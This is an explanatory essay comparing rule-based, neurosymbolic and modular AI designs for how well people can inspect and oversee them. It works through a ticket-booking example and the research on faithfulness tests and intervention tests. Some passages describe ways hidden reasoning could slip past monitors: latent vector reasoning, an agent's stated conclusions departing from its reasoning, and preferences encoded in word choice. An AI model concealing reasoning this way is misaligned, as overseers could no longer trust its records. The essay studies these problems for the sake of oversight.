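# Whether building AI from explicit cognitive modules makes it easier to inspect and oversee

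## What counts as a cognitive module, and what it means to inspect one

To build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that plans and acts, developers can train a single network to turn inputs into actions, or they can assemble separate parts for functions such as memory, planning and action, with readable records passing between the parts. Supporters of separate parts argue that the records let people see what a system is doing and correct it. Assessing that argument requires first establishing what counts as a separate part and what a reader can learn from its records.

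Suppose an assistant has to buy the cheapest ticket for a train that reaches Lyon before noon on Friday. If the assistant is a single network, it takes in the traveller's message and the booking site's pages and outputs clicks and keystrokes, with only arrays of numbers in between. If it is built from separate parts, a planner turns the message into constraints: Lyon, Friday, arrive before 12:00, lowest fare. An action part fetches the timetable, and a memory stores it beside the constraints. A selector compares the timetable with the constraints and chooses a train, and the action part pays for the ticket. Anyone who opens the memory before payment can read the constraints, the available trains and the choice.

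### Networks, modules and interfaces

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic, using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce a measure of error called the loss. A language model is a neural network that estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It writes by drawing one token after another from those estimates.

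End-to-end training adjusts all of a network's parameters against a single loss. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) describe in *Beyond Monolithic Models* how the network's representations, intermediate computations and choice of output all develop together, so changing one can disturb the others. Retraining the ticket network to read dates better may also change how it weighs fares. Training also doesn't require the network to record "before 12:00" explicitly at any point before it makes a booking.

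A cognitive module is a separately built part of an AI system that the designer has assigned one mental function. The idea comes from cognitive architectures, which *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes as systems that explicitly set up processes such as perception, memory and planning to imitate human thought. A module may contain a neural network. The ticket assistant's planner and selector could even be two calls to the same language model with different instructions. They would still count as two modules because each has its own task and the designer has fixed what passes between them.

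Modules pass information to each other through interfaces, where an overseer can read or edit it. Schuler and colleagues want interfaces to carry "typed" objects, with declared fields and permitted values. For example, if the planner's record has a field for latest arrival that accepts only a clock time, ordinary software can reject "before lunch". A free-text note from planner to selector is also an interface, but it is harder for software to check. Schuler and colleagues acknowledge that typed interfaces make the declared contents checkable but don't guarantee that those contents capture all the reasoning that happens afterwards.

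A system can have many parts without having many cognitive modules. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent that devises a strategy and launches several sub-agents to search in parallel. The lead agent acts as a planner, and its instructions to the sub-agents form an interface. But if five sub-agents each search a different rail operator's site, they divide the workload rather than the cognitive functions. Each sub-agent still remembers, plans and chooses on its own, so adding a sixth would not make any of those functions easier to see.

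Many large language models also contain components called "experts". In these mixture-of-experts models, some layers contain a set of small sub-networks. A learned router scores them for every token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their weighted outputs. The main purpose is to save computation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) labelled hundreds of experts automatically and found that they do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found less tidy specialisation. For each expert, it took the 20 internal features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, and assigned each feature to one of about 50 clusters by meaning. The features of an expert with one coherent subject would all fall in a single cluster, while random assignment would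 spread them over about 16.6. Experts in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 11.3. The two papers disagree about how neatly an expert can be described, but neither identifies an expert that holds the model's plan, which an overseer could then inspect.

Specialised parts can also form in a network without anyone designing them. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) distinguishes structural modularity, where groups of units are more densely connected to each other than to the rest of the network, from functional modularity, where components work somewhat independently on specialised tasks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that functional modules can exist even when every neuron responds to a mixture of things, because a module may lie along directions that combine many neurons. Researchers have to find these modules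 and work out what they do. A designed module is already labelled, but the label describes what the designer intended, and the module may have learned to do something else.

### Inspecting and overseeing

Inspectability is how well a person or tool can learn from a system's internal records why it acts as it does. Oversight means using that knowledge to predict, stop or correct the system's behaviour. Inspectability is not enough for effective oversight, because readable records can supply only knowledge. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an effective overseer needs: knowledge of the risk and of what would avert it ("epistemic access"), an available action that would avert it ("causal power"), the self-control to carry the action out, and the intention to do so.

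*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar requirement in its definition of human oversight, under which people monitor a system and intervene when its operation creates risks. Interventions range from correcting one output to redesigning the system, and all require both understanding and control. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

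The ticket assistant's owner might want to use its records for four things. The first is to predict which train the assistant will book by reading the constraint line. The second is to locate an error. If a ticket arrives for a train that gets in at 14:20, the owner wants to know whether the planner misinterpreted "noon" or the selector misread the timetable. The third is to correct the error by editing a line, without retraining anything. The fourth is to stop the purchase before it goes through.

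Stopping a purchase requires the least inspection. A rule that holds every payment until the owner approves it works as well with an end-to-end network as with explicit modules, and the owner can judge the proposed ticket without knowing how the assistant chose it. A complete and accurate log makes the system fully inspectable, but it can't prevent a mistaken purchase if nobody reads it until afterward. Finding and repairing faults inside the system depends much more on its records, so the case for explicit modules rests mostly on those tasks.

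European law asks for a similar mix of abilities. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to enable overseers to monitor operation, detect anomalies, interpret outputs correctly, override them, and halt the system in a safe state. It does not require a particular architecture. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, a 2026 amendment moved the start date for one large group of these systems, those in Annex III, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

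### When a readable record explains behaviour

*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) states that people can inspect and debug each module's output independently. Its experiment measured the stability of features inside a language model, not this benefit, so the claim remains a design argument. For the claim to hold in the ticket assistant, people must be able to read the planner's record correctly, later steps must use that record, and no other important information may reach those steps without appearing in it.

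A system with clear modules can still be unreadable. Luthra's perception modules communicate through a shared space of numerical vectors, which a person cannot read without further tools. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes language models that reason by feeding internal vectors back into themselves instead of writing out steps, and these vectors have no inherent meaning as text. Written reasoning is much easier to read. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, scored the reasoning of five models on hard problems that the models had solved. All five scored above 97% for "legibility", meaning that a person could follow the text. However, the grader was a language model, and a person can follow a text and still misread it, for example by taking "before 12:00" for a departure time.

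A readable record may also have no effect. The selector might ignore the constraint line and go back to the traveller's message, or read the line and then depart from it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, looked for such departures in a poker simulator where every decision has a verifiable reference action. The study separates two steps, from the agent's reasoning to its stated conclusion and from that conclusion to its action. In 13.9% of decisions, the agent restated a rule and estimated the inputs correctly, but then reached a conclusion that contradicted the rule. Instructing it to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate to 6.8%. In such cases, an overseer who checked the rule and the inputs would have found no error in either, but would still have mispredicted the agent's conclusion.

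The most demanding requirement is that no information bypasses the record. If the booking site carries a banner advertising one rail operator, and the selector sees the page as well as the record, it may favour that operator while the record still reads "lowest fare". Emmons and colleagues measure a related property, "coverage", which is whether the written reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Coverage is a weaker requirement, because a text can contain a sufficient argument for an answer that the model reached in another way. Emmons and colleagues explicitly distinguish their measures from whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning.

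Probability notation makes the requirement exact. Let x be the input (the message and the web pages), m the record (the constraints and the list of trains) and a the action (the booking). Nothing gets past the record if

P(a | m, x) = P(a | m).

Someone who already knows the record m can't predict the action, here the booking, any better by also learning the input x. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, train language models under this restriction. The model reads a question and writes out its reasoning, then must answer from that reasoning alone, with the question removed.

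The equation cannot replace the other two conditions. A selector that books the same train every day satisfies it while ignoring the record. A planner could also encode a preference for one operator in its choice between "before 12:00" and "before noon". The equation would still hold, because the selector would get the preference from the record, but a human reader would see no difference between the two phrases. Viteri and colleagues accept that such codes are possible in principle. They argue that their training discourages them, and note that other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, could use the same written reasoning. To rule out such codes by definition, m must stand for the record's readable meaning, not its exact wording. Leakage is then any information that influences behaviour without appearing in that meaning, whether it bypasses the interface, like the banner, or passes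 through it, like the choice of phrase.

### The intervention test

An intervention test can show whether the ticket assistant's selector relies on the record. Ordinary use cannot, because the planner writes 12:00 each time the traveller asks for noon, so a selector that reads only the message books the same train as one that reads only the record. The tester edits the record, leaves the message alone, reruns the later steps and checks whether the behaviour changes to match what the edited record means.

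Suppose four trains run on Friday. One arrives at 10:55 and costs €62, one at 11:40 for €48, one at 14:20 for €29, and one at 16:05 for €19. With the deadline recorded as "before 12:00", the right choice is the 11:40, the cheapest train that arrives in time. The tester then changes that line to "before 15:00", which makes the 14:20 correct. If the assistant books the 14:20, the selector has followed the edit. If it still books the 11:40, the selector is taking the deadline from somewhere else, most likely the message. If it books the 16:05, the edit affected the selector but didn't determine its choice. Changing the line to "before 13:00" would be too small an edit to test this, because the 11:40 would still be correct.

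A selector could pass this test even if the banner affects its choice on other days. To look for leakage, the tester instead holds the record fixed and changes the message or the page. If nothing leaks, the booking should stay the same.

In longer tasks, the tester must also decide which steps to rerun. *Project Ariadne* (2026) forces step k of an agent's reasoning to take a new value, written do(s_k = s'_k), and then regenerates every later step. A later step with access to the message might correct the mismatch by restoring the noon deadline, so a failed test does not by itself identify the module at fault.

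Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran intervention tests on 12 language models. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the record into the decision, such as adding up the items on a grading checklist, so that each edit to the record had one correct result. They measured how often a model's decision matched its own record, and then how often it matched both before and after an edit. On three of the four tasks, the second figure was lower by 18 to 23 percentage points on average. When predicting the output of short programs, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own record in 74% of cases, but matched both before and after an edit in only 16%. Checking that a record and an action agree, as a person reviewing logs would naturally do, can therefore greatly overstate how much the record affects the action.

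Edits that introduced an error also tended to change the decision more reliably than edits that corrected one. This is a drawback for oversight, because overseers mostly want to correct errors. All 12 models were open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers turned off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode, so these effects may be larger or smaller in newer systems.

Most of the gap disappeared when Somov and colleagues had the models pass the record to an external program that applied the rule. The ticket assistant could likewise use a few lines of code to discard late trains and sort the rest by fare. Code that never receives the message or the web page cannot respond to either. The language model would still have to pass on the edited record accurately, which some of the smaller models failed to do. The remedy also works only where a fixed rule can make the choice, and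 a request for "a reasonable price without too early a start" requires judgement.

Researchers take four main positions on how to build systems that people can inspect. Some favour classical cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R, which have explicit memories and rules. Others favour neurosymbolic systems, in which neural networks produce symbols for a logical or programmed part to reason over. Concept bottlenecks, which route decisions through human-named concepts, are closely related. A third group builds modular LLM agents, programs that call a large language model for several functions and store the results as text, as in the CoALA framework. A fourth group keeps the end-to-end network and inspects it after training. Researchers disagree about whether modules perform the functions their labels describe, whether information bypasses the readable interfaces, whether reading the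 parts is enough to oversee the whole, and how much the structure reduces capability.

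## The case for rule-based cognitive architectures

Classical cognitive architectures offer the most complete readability. Their builders write an agent's skills as if-then rules and its beliefs as short symbolic facts, so a person can in principle print out both and use them to trace each decision. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes Soar and ACT-R as the two oldest and most widely used of these systems. Laird has worked on Soar for four decades and uses it to build general AI agents, while John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed ACT-R mainly to model human thought. Laird counts openness to introspection among the benefits of reasoning with symbols, though oversight is not the stated aim of either project.

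### How Soar reaches a decision

Soar stores the current situation in working memory as triples of an object, an attribute and a value, such as (request, arrive-before, 12:00). It has three long-term memories: procedural memory for rules, semantic memory for facts, and episodic memory for snapshots of past situations. Soar chooses among operators, which can be external actions, such as moving a robot forward, or internal ones, such as adding two numbers. Separate rules propose, evaluate and apply each operator.

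Each decision cycle begins with an input phase, in which perceptions and retrieved memories enter working memory. All rules whose conditions match then fire in parallel. Some add descriptions, for example that an object less than eight inches away is close enough to pick up. Others propose operators or add preferences, for example that one operator is better than another or that Soar should reject an operator. When the rules have nothing more to add or withdraw, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. That operator's application rules then change working memory or issue a command, which the output phase sends to the motor system or another module.

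Descriptions, proposals and preferences last only as long as the facts they depend on. If an obstacle comes within range of a robot, the proposal to move forward disappears. An overseer who corrects a fact in working memory therefore doesn't have to find and remove the preferences that depended on it.

Sometimes Soar's rules don't determine what to do next, which Laird calls an impasse. The rules may propose no operator, propose several without a basis for choosing one, or not specify how to apply the selected operator. Soar responds by opening a substate, a temporary workspace with the subgoal of finding the missing knowledge, and runs the same decision cycle inside it. The Soar manual gives the example of a look-ahead search, in which the agent simulates the candidate operators and compares the results.

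Once the substate has produced a result, a learning mechanism called chunking can turn the solution into a new rule. Soar traces back through the rule firings that led to the result and collects the facts they tested. If a fact existed only inside the substate, Soar keeps tracing back until it reaches facts from the original situation. Those facts become the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. The next time those conditions hold, the new rule fires at once and the impasse doesn't arise.

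### A trace of the ticket purchase

Suppose a Soar agent has to buy the ticket to Lyon, with the same four trains as before. Its designer has written a rule that rejects late trains but none that compares fares. In plain words instead of Soar's notation, the trace could look like this:

```
FACTS     request: Lyon, arrive before 12:00, prefer lowest fare
          train A: arrives 10:55, €62    train B: arrives 11:40, €48
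          train C: arrives 14:20, €29    train D: arrives 16:05, €19
PROPOSE   buy A, buy B, buy C, buy D     (rule: offer-each-train)
EVALUATE  reject buy C, reject buy D     (rule: too-late)
IMPASSE   tie between buy A and buy B
SUBGOAL   simulate buy A: €62 spent
          simulate buy B: €48 spent
RESULT    buy B is better than buy A     (rule: less-spent-is-better)
SELECT    buy B
APPLY     send purchase command for B    (rule: pay)
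LEARN     IF the request prefers the lowest fare
          and two trains are proposed
          and one costs less than the other
          THEN prefer the cheaper one
```

The owner can see which trains the agent considered, which rule removed two of them, and why the agent preferred the 11:40 to the 10:55. If a ticket for the 14:20 had arrived instead, the owner would check whether the deadline was wrong or the *too-late* rule was faulty, and could fix either by editing one line.

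The agent also passes the intervention test. If the owner changes the deadline to 15:00, *too-late* no longer matches train C, so the agent no longer rejects it. Using the newly learned rule, the agent then prefers C to both A and B and buys a ticket for the 14:20. Somov and colleagues tried a remedy in which a program applies the rule, and Soar in effect extends that remedy to the whole decision.

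Leakage is also easier to rule out, because a rule's conditions list everything it responds to. A banner on the booking site can affect the choice between trains only if it changes a fact in working memory or if some rule tests for it, and the owner can search the conditions for such a rule. This guarantee doesn't cover how facts get into working memory. If the software that reads the web page records €48 as €84, the purchase will be wrong even though every later step is readable.

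Soar can also learn from reward, storing what it learns as numeric preferences that estimate how well an operator will turn out. These numbers influence a choice only when the other preferences leave it open. Laird points out that designers therefore needn't rely on reward to keep an agent out of danger, since they can write rules against dangerous actions from the start. However much reward the agent gets for cheap tickets, it still won't choose either of the two trains that *too-late* rejects. An end-to-end network has no comparable place for a rule that training can't outweigh.

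Reading a larger agent takes more work. Episodic memory stores a snapshot after every decision, and Laird suggests replaying the snapshots to debug a course of action. But they leave out substates, and Soar deletes a substate's contents once it resolves the impasse. The ticket agent's episodes would show that it preferred B but not how it compared the fares. The owner needs a separate log to recover that reasoning.

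Soar's *explain* command shows how Soar formed a learned rule. When a user turns recording on, the command keeps the rule firings behind each new rule and lets the user step through them. The manual's example is a learned rule for moving a robot gripper, with 14 conditions and two actions, which summarises five rule firings. The manual also says that the current version of chunking, Soar's rule-learning mechanism, makes it "far more difficult to understand how the learned rules were formed", and presents the command as a partial remedy. According to Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning* chapter, learned rules can express anything that hand-written ones can, but chunking is off by default. Marinier warns in *Debugging guidance* that Soar has around 100 commands and similar features, and that users need significant experience to know which ones matter.

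A complete list of an agent's rules also isn't enough to predict its behaviour. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025), which describes a Soar agent that learns words from a human instructor, attributes complex behaviour in Soar to the interaction between the agent's knowledge and its environment rather than to plans written in advance. An overseer often has to run an agent in the situation of interest to find out what it will do, and can then use the trace to explain what happened.

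### ACT-R and the numbers behind retrieval

ACT-R divides the mind into modules that communicate through an even narrower interface. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, describes modules for vision, control of the hands, memory for facts, and current goals. Each module places its output in a buffer, which holds a single "chunk", a small bundle of facts (Soar uses the word for a learned rule). A central system matches rules against the buffers and fires one rule per cycle, about every 50 milliseconds. It has no access to anything else inside the modules.

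An overseer who wants a compact record can use the buffers. At any moment, a handful of them, each holding one chunk, contain everything the next rule can respond to. However, they don't show how a module arrived at its output, such as the calculation that produces the memory module's output.

Every stored chunk has an activation, which determines how likely ACT-R is to retrieve it and how quickly. Part of this is the base-level activation, B, which depends on when the agent used the chunk in the past:

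B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times since each use, and d sets how fast the effect of a use fades. The usual value of d is 0.5. Suppose an ACT-R ticket assistant has used its memory of the 11:40's fare, €48, three times: 1, 4 and 9 seconds ago. Then

B = ln(1^−0.5 + 4^−0.5 + 9^−0.5) = ln(1 + 0.5 + 0.333) ≈ 0.61.

Suppose the operator has raised the 11:40's fare from €48 to €66, and the assistant stored the new fare as a separate chunk 2 seconds ago and hasn't used it since. The new chunk's base-level activation is ln(2^−0.5), or about −0.35. ACT-R also adds an amount for relevance to the current goal, but assume this is equal because both chunks concern the same train. The assistant will then usually retrieve the outdated €48 and buy the 11:40, even though the 10:55 at €62 is now cheaper. The buffer shows which fare the assistant retrieved, but it contains no verbal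 reason for the choice, because the assistant retrieved the old fare only on the basis of its higher base-level activation (0.61, compared with −0.35 for the new fare).

ACT-R also uses numbers to choose between rules. It gives each rule a utility, U = PG − C, where P is the estimated probability that using the rule will achieve the goal, G is the goal's value and C is the expected cost. The agent learns P and C from experience. Random noise affects each choice, so two runs with identical buffers can end differently. With the noise setting that Anderson and colleagues typically use, a rule whose utility is 0.5 higher than its only rival's fires about 73% of the time.

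Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, finds that both architectures separate "agent data" (facts and rules) from "metadata" (activations and utilities), which the architecture maintains automatically. Soar also uses activation when it retrieves facts from semantic memory. An agent's rules can't test the metadata or change them directly, which Laird describes as a "wall" between the two kinds of data. An agent on either architecture therefore can't report its activations as reasons, though a programmer can still log them.

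The builders can fairly reply that B has a stated meaning. Anderson and colleagues derive the base-level formula from a study of how often people need information again, and they interpret B as the log odds that the agent will need the chunk. Anyone with a list of past uses can recompute it by hand. A reader learns far more from B than from a typical neural network parameter. But B measures past usefulness, so an overseer can't use it to check whether the chunk is true. To correct the ticket assistant, an overseer has to delete or amend the old fare, because adding the right one may have no effect.

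### What MYCIN could and could not explain

MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, is the best-documented attempt to let users question a rule-based system. It helped doctors identify bacterial infections and choose drugs. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists, and did not try to imitate the whole mind. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN produced its explanations from a "history tree" of its goals, which it built as it worked. The tree recorded the rules MYCIN tried for each goal and why any of them failed. The rules used only 60 basic functions, each with a template, so the program could translate any rule into English.

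In one consultation, MYCIN prompted a doctor to enter whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN displayed the question's purpose, which was to help determine the organism's category, along with three facts it had already established and Rule 037. Under that rule, an infection caught outside hospital would be strong evidence, rated 0.8, for a family of bacteria called Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again displayed the goal one level up, which was to identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to see how MYCIN had established any fact. MYCIN traced one fact to Rule 027 and another to the doctor's answer to question 11.

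MYCIN's explanations came from the rules and history that produced its behaviour, whereas a language model asked for its reasons may compose a plausible story afterwards. Many newer systems don't explain their behaviour as faithfully as MYCIN did.

William Clancey found that MYCIN's explanations lacked the reasons behind its rules when he tried to use those rules to teach medical students, in a program called GUIDON. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug accumulates in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule includes neither fact, so MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule but not why the rule was sound.

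Omitting the reason for a rule makes the rule harder to correct. A doctor treating a seven-year-old with a life-threatening infection might use a drug that stains children's teeth, despite a rule against it, if no other drug would work. To make that exception, the doctor has to know whether the rule prevents a cosmetic harm or a fatal one, which the rule alone doesn't show.

Clancey also found knowledge hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial, because the rule's author had put the conditions in that order. It tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which reflected only when people had entered them. Some rules existed mainly to control when others would run. The certainty ratings combined the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment,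 so a reader who took 0.8 for a probability would misread it.

The builders responded by making more of the system's knowledge explicit. Clancey proposed adding three kinds of knowledge around each rule: the strategy that determines when to consider it, the structure that relates its concepts, and the support that justifies it. The related technical report, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, argues that this makes a system easier to understand and modify. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that used causal reasoning and adapted its explanations to the user's expertise.

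Soar removes part of the problem by design. Its rules fire in parallel, and explicit preferences settle which operator comes first, so priorities needn't be implicit in the order of rules or conditions. The *explain* command can also show how a learned rule was derived, but the derivation ends at hand-written rules, which lack justifications just as MYCIN's did. Some of those justifications may never have been available, since Clancey reports that physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct. In a later retrospective, Clancey regretted labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows" and suggested "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" instead.

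### The cost of writing knowledge by hand

Someone has to write all those rules and keep them up to date. Maintenance was a problem for XCON, also known as R1, Digital Equipment Corporation's expert system for working out which components a customer's computer order needed. Over the 1980s it grew to thousands of rules, which engineers had to keep revising as the company's products changed. Clancey's findings on MYCIN suggest why such revision is hard. If some rules exist to control others, and their order carries unstated meaning, an engineer can fully understand a single rule and still not foresee the effects of changing it.

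Soar's builders have shown that large hand-written systems can work. TacAir-Soar, a Soar agent from the 1990s with more than 8,000 rules, could fly every type of US tactical air mission for fixed-wing aircraft in simulation. Laird also reports that Soar agents have made decisions in real time with millions of items in memory. To reduce the work of writing rules by hand, Soar's builders also let agents learn from instruction. Rosie, a Soar agent under development since 2011, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from people who explained the goals and legal moves in restricted English.

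Laird assesses Soar against a list of abilities needed for general intelligence and rates eight as achieved, five as partial and two, including common sense, as missing. Rosie makes little further progress without close human guidance, and Laird considers Soar agents' inability to build themselves up from basic knowledge the most serious gap. Sumers and colleagues, whose CoALA framework borrows its memories and decision loop from Soar, say AI researchers lost interest in such architectures because they work only in domains that logical statements can describe and need many rules in advance. The ticket agent handles "before 12:00" with one rule, but if a user asked for a reasonable price, its designer would have to have anticipated what different users consider reasonable.

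### Language models as a source of rules

Language models have much of the general knowledge that Soar lacks, and several projects from 2025 use them to supply it. These projects connect the two systems at different points, so they affect the trace in different ways.

*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a robot built around a Soar agent. A language model translates people's words into symbols, provides common-sense knowledge, and translates the agent's symbols back into words. Soar's decisions remain traceable, but the translations are weak points. If the model turns "by noon" into "after noon", the trace will show sound reasoning about the wrong request. An English explanation could also differ from the symbols behind it, a risk that was much lower with MYCIN's fixed templates. When the stakes are high, an overseer should read the symbols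 themselves.

In *NL2GenSym* (2025), language models write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. This reduces programming work, and people can still inspect the finished rules before the agent uses them. Overseers then have to review rules that nobody on the team wrote, which still requires someone who knows Soar.

*CogRec* (2025) combines a Soar agent with a language model to recommend products or other items to users. When the agent reaches an impasse, it queries the language model with a description of the situation. Chunking then converts the answer into a permanent, general rule, so the agent can handle similar cases without querying the model again.

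If the ticket agent were built this way, it could break the tie between the 10:55 and the 11:40 by asking a language model, which might recommend the 10:55 on the grounds that its operator is more reliable. The agent may then learn to prefer this operator whenever two trains tie. The owner can read and delete the new rule, which is an advantage over consulting the model every time, when the same bias could influence each purchase without ever appearing as a rule. But any evidence for the operator's reliability stays inside the model, so tracing the rule's origin would lead only to the model's answer. The agent would have acquired a rule without a justification, as MYCIN did from its doctors, but this time from a source that can invent a convincing reason on request.

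Laird explains that chunking also requires decisions in the substate to be deterministic, so that the same situation always produces the same result, and that Soar therefore doesn't use it for choices based on numeric preferences. A language model might violate this requirement by recommending a different train each time it is asked about the same pair, and chunking would make its first answer permanent. Designers could ask the model several times and keep only consistent answers, or hold each new rule until a person approves it. Approval would restore some of the control designers had when they wrote rules by hand, but also some of the work.

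## The case for networks joined to symbolic parts

Soar's rules can compare fares only after other software has read them off the booking site. Hand-coded rules are bad at this kind of reading, because web pages, photographs and handwriting vary in more ways than a designer can anticipate. Neural networks learn from examples to handle the variation, so neurosymbolic systems use a network for perception and keep the reasoning explicit.

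The case for leaving perception to a network and reasoning to symbolic rules is that people often can't describe how they perceive something but can easily check the result. Someone who couldn't write down rules for recognising a handwritten 4 can still confirm that a particular one is a 4. Rules for reasoning are often easy to write down. People know that 3 and 5 make 8 and that cars must stop at red lights, and they want those rules to hold every time. If the network only has to produce symbols, an overseer can compare them with the input and correct any that are wrong, without reading the network's internal numbers.

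### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model decides in two stages. A network g predicts a list of concepts that people have named, and a second function f computes the answer from those concepts alone:

c = g(x), y = f(c).

Suppose the ticket assistant receives a picture of an offer and has to predict whether the traveller would accept it. The designer chooses three concepts: the train arrives before noon, the journey is direct, and the ticket is refundable. The network gives each a score between 0 and 1. The function f can be as simple as a weighted sum,

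s = −5 + 4 × (before noon) + 2 × (direct) + 1 × (refundable),

which the formula 1/(1 + e^−s) turns into a probability.

The offer is for a non-refundable ticket on a direct service arriving at 11:40, but the network misreads the arrival time as 17:40. It scores the concepts 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, so s is −2.6 and the probability of acceptance is 7%. The owner sees the 0.1 next to "before noon", looks at the picture and changes the score to 1. Rerunning f gives s = 1.0 and a probability of 73%. The owner has corrected the prediction without retraining anything or learning how g reads clock times.

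Training has to keep the scores tied to their names. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, describe training examples that contain the input, the right answer and the right value of every concept. One version trains both stages together to reduce

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss.

The task loss penalises wrong answers, the concept loss penalises wrong scores, and λ sets the weight of the concept loss. If the traveller did accept the misread offer, a standard logarithmic task loss is −ln 0.069, or about 2.67. The concept loss is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.9 − ln 0.8, or about 2.63, and the arrival time accounts for 2.30 of it. Training will therefore mostly change how the network reads arrival times. If λ were zero, training would penalise only wrong answers, and the network could use the "refundable" score for anything that helped f.

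Because f never receives the picture, the model satisfies P(a | m, x) = P(a | m) by construction, where the record m is the set of scores. Information can still leak through the scores.

The design also assumes that the concepts contain everything in the input that helps predict the answer. If the traveller cares about luggage space, the designer has to add a fourth concept and find someone to label it in the training examples. Concept bottlenecks therefore suit decisions whose relevant features people can list in advance.

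### Neural module networks

A fixed list of concepts is little help when each question combines them in a new way. A neural module network instead assembles a program for each question out of small trained networks. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, give the example of deciding whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" is true of a pair of images. The sentence becomes this program:

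```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

The program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and checks whether the two numbers match. Before it runs, an object detector draws boxes around things in the images. The *find* module receives the word "dogs" and gives each box a probability of containing a dog. The *filter* module takes those probabilities and the word "black", and should give high probabilities only to boxes with black dogs. With boxes around a black dog, a brown dog and a chair, the modules might produce:

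| Step | Black dog | Brown dog | Chair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find[dogs] | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.90 |
| filter[black](find[dogs]) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The simplest version of *count* adds up each row. It gets about two dogs and one black dog, so the answer is "false". If *find* had missed the brown dog and scored it 0.05, both sums would have been close to one and the answer would have been "true". An overseer who read the table would see which box had the wrong score, and could raise that score and rerun the later modules.

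Adding up probabilities can give the wrong count. Two overlapping boxes around one dog count as two dogs, and 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each count as one dog even when there is none. Subramanian and colleagues also tested a *count* module with fewer than 300 parameters that learns to discount overlapping boxes and low probabilities. Neither version of *count* can detect dogs itself, because neither has access to the boxes' visual features. This restriction encourages *find* and *filter* to perform their intended functions, but Subramanian and colleagues found that training on final answers alone doesn't ensure that modules do what their names suggest.

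The method also works on text. To find the longest touchdown in a report on an American football game, the program *find-max-num(find[touchdown])* marks the touchdowns in the text and picks the one with the largest number. The researchers supplied correct programs for the image task, but a trained parser writes them for the text task. An overseer therefore has to check that the program matches the question, because the modules could run perfectly and still answer a different one.

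The parser can also choose a module called *extract-answer*, which predicts the answer without any intermediate steps. The module is useful for questions that the others can't express, but it leaves an overseer nothing to inspect except the answer. The program does at least show when the system has used it.

### Logic-constrained systems

Most steps in a neural module network are learned, so they can go wrong even when the program is correct. Logic-constrained systems use learning only to recognise symbols and leave the rest to written rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into a concept extractor, which assigns probabilities to symbols, and an inference layer, which uses prior knowledge to derive the answer. DeepProbLog, a well-known example, is a programming language in which a network's outputs serve as the probabilities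 of facts in a logic program.

For an input x, the probability of an answer y is

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | c, K) × P(c | x),

where the sum runs over every possible combination of symbols c. If the rules leave no room for doubt, P(y | c, K) is 1 when c leads to y and 0 when it doesn't. The system then only has to add up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to each answer.

Suppose the system has to add two handwritten digits. The network gives the first a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 4. It gives the second a probability of 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 4. That leaves four combinations:

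| First digit | Second digit | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |

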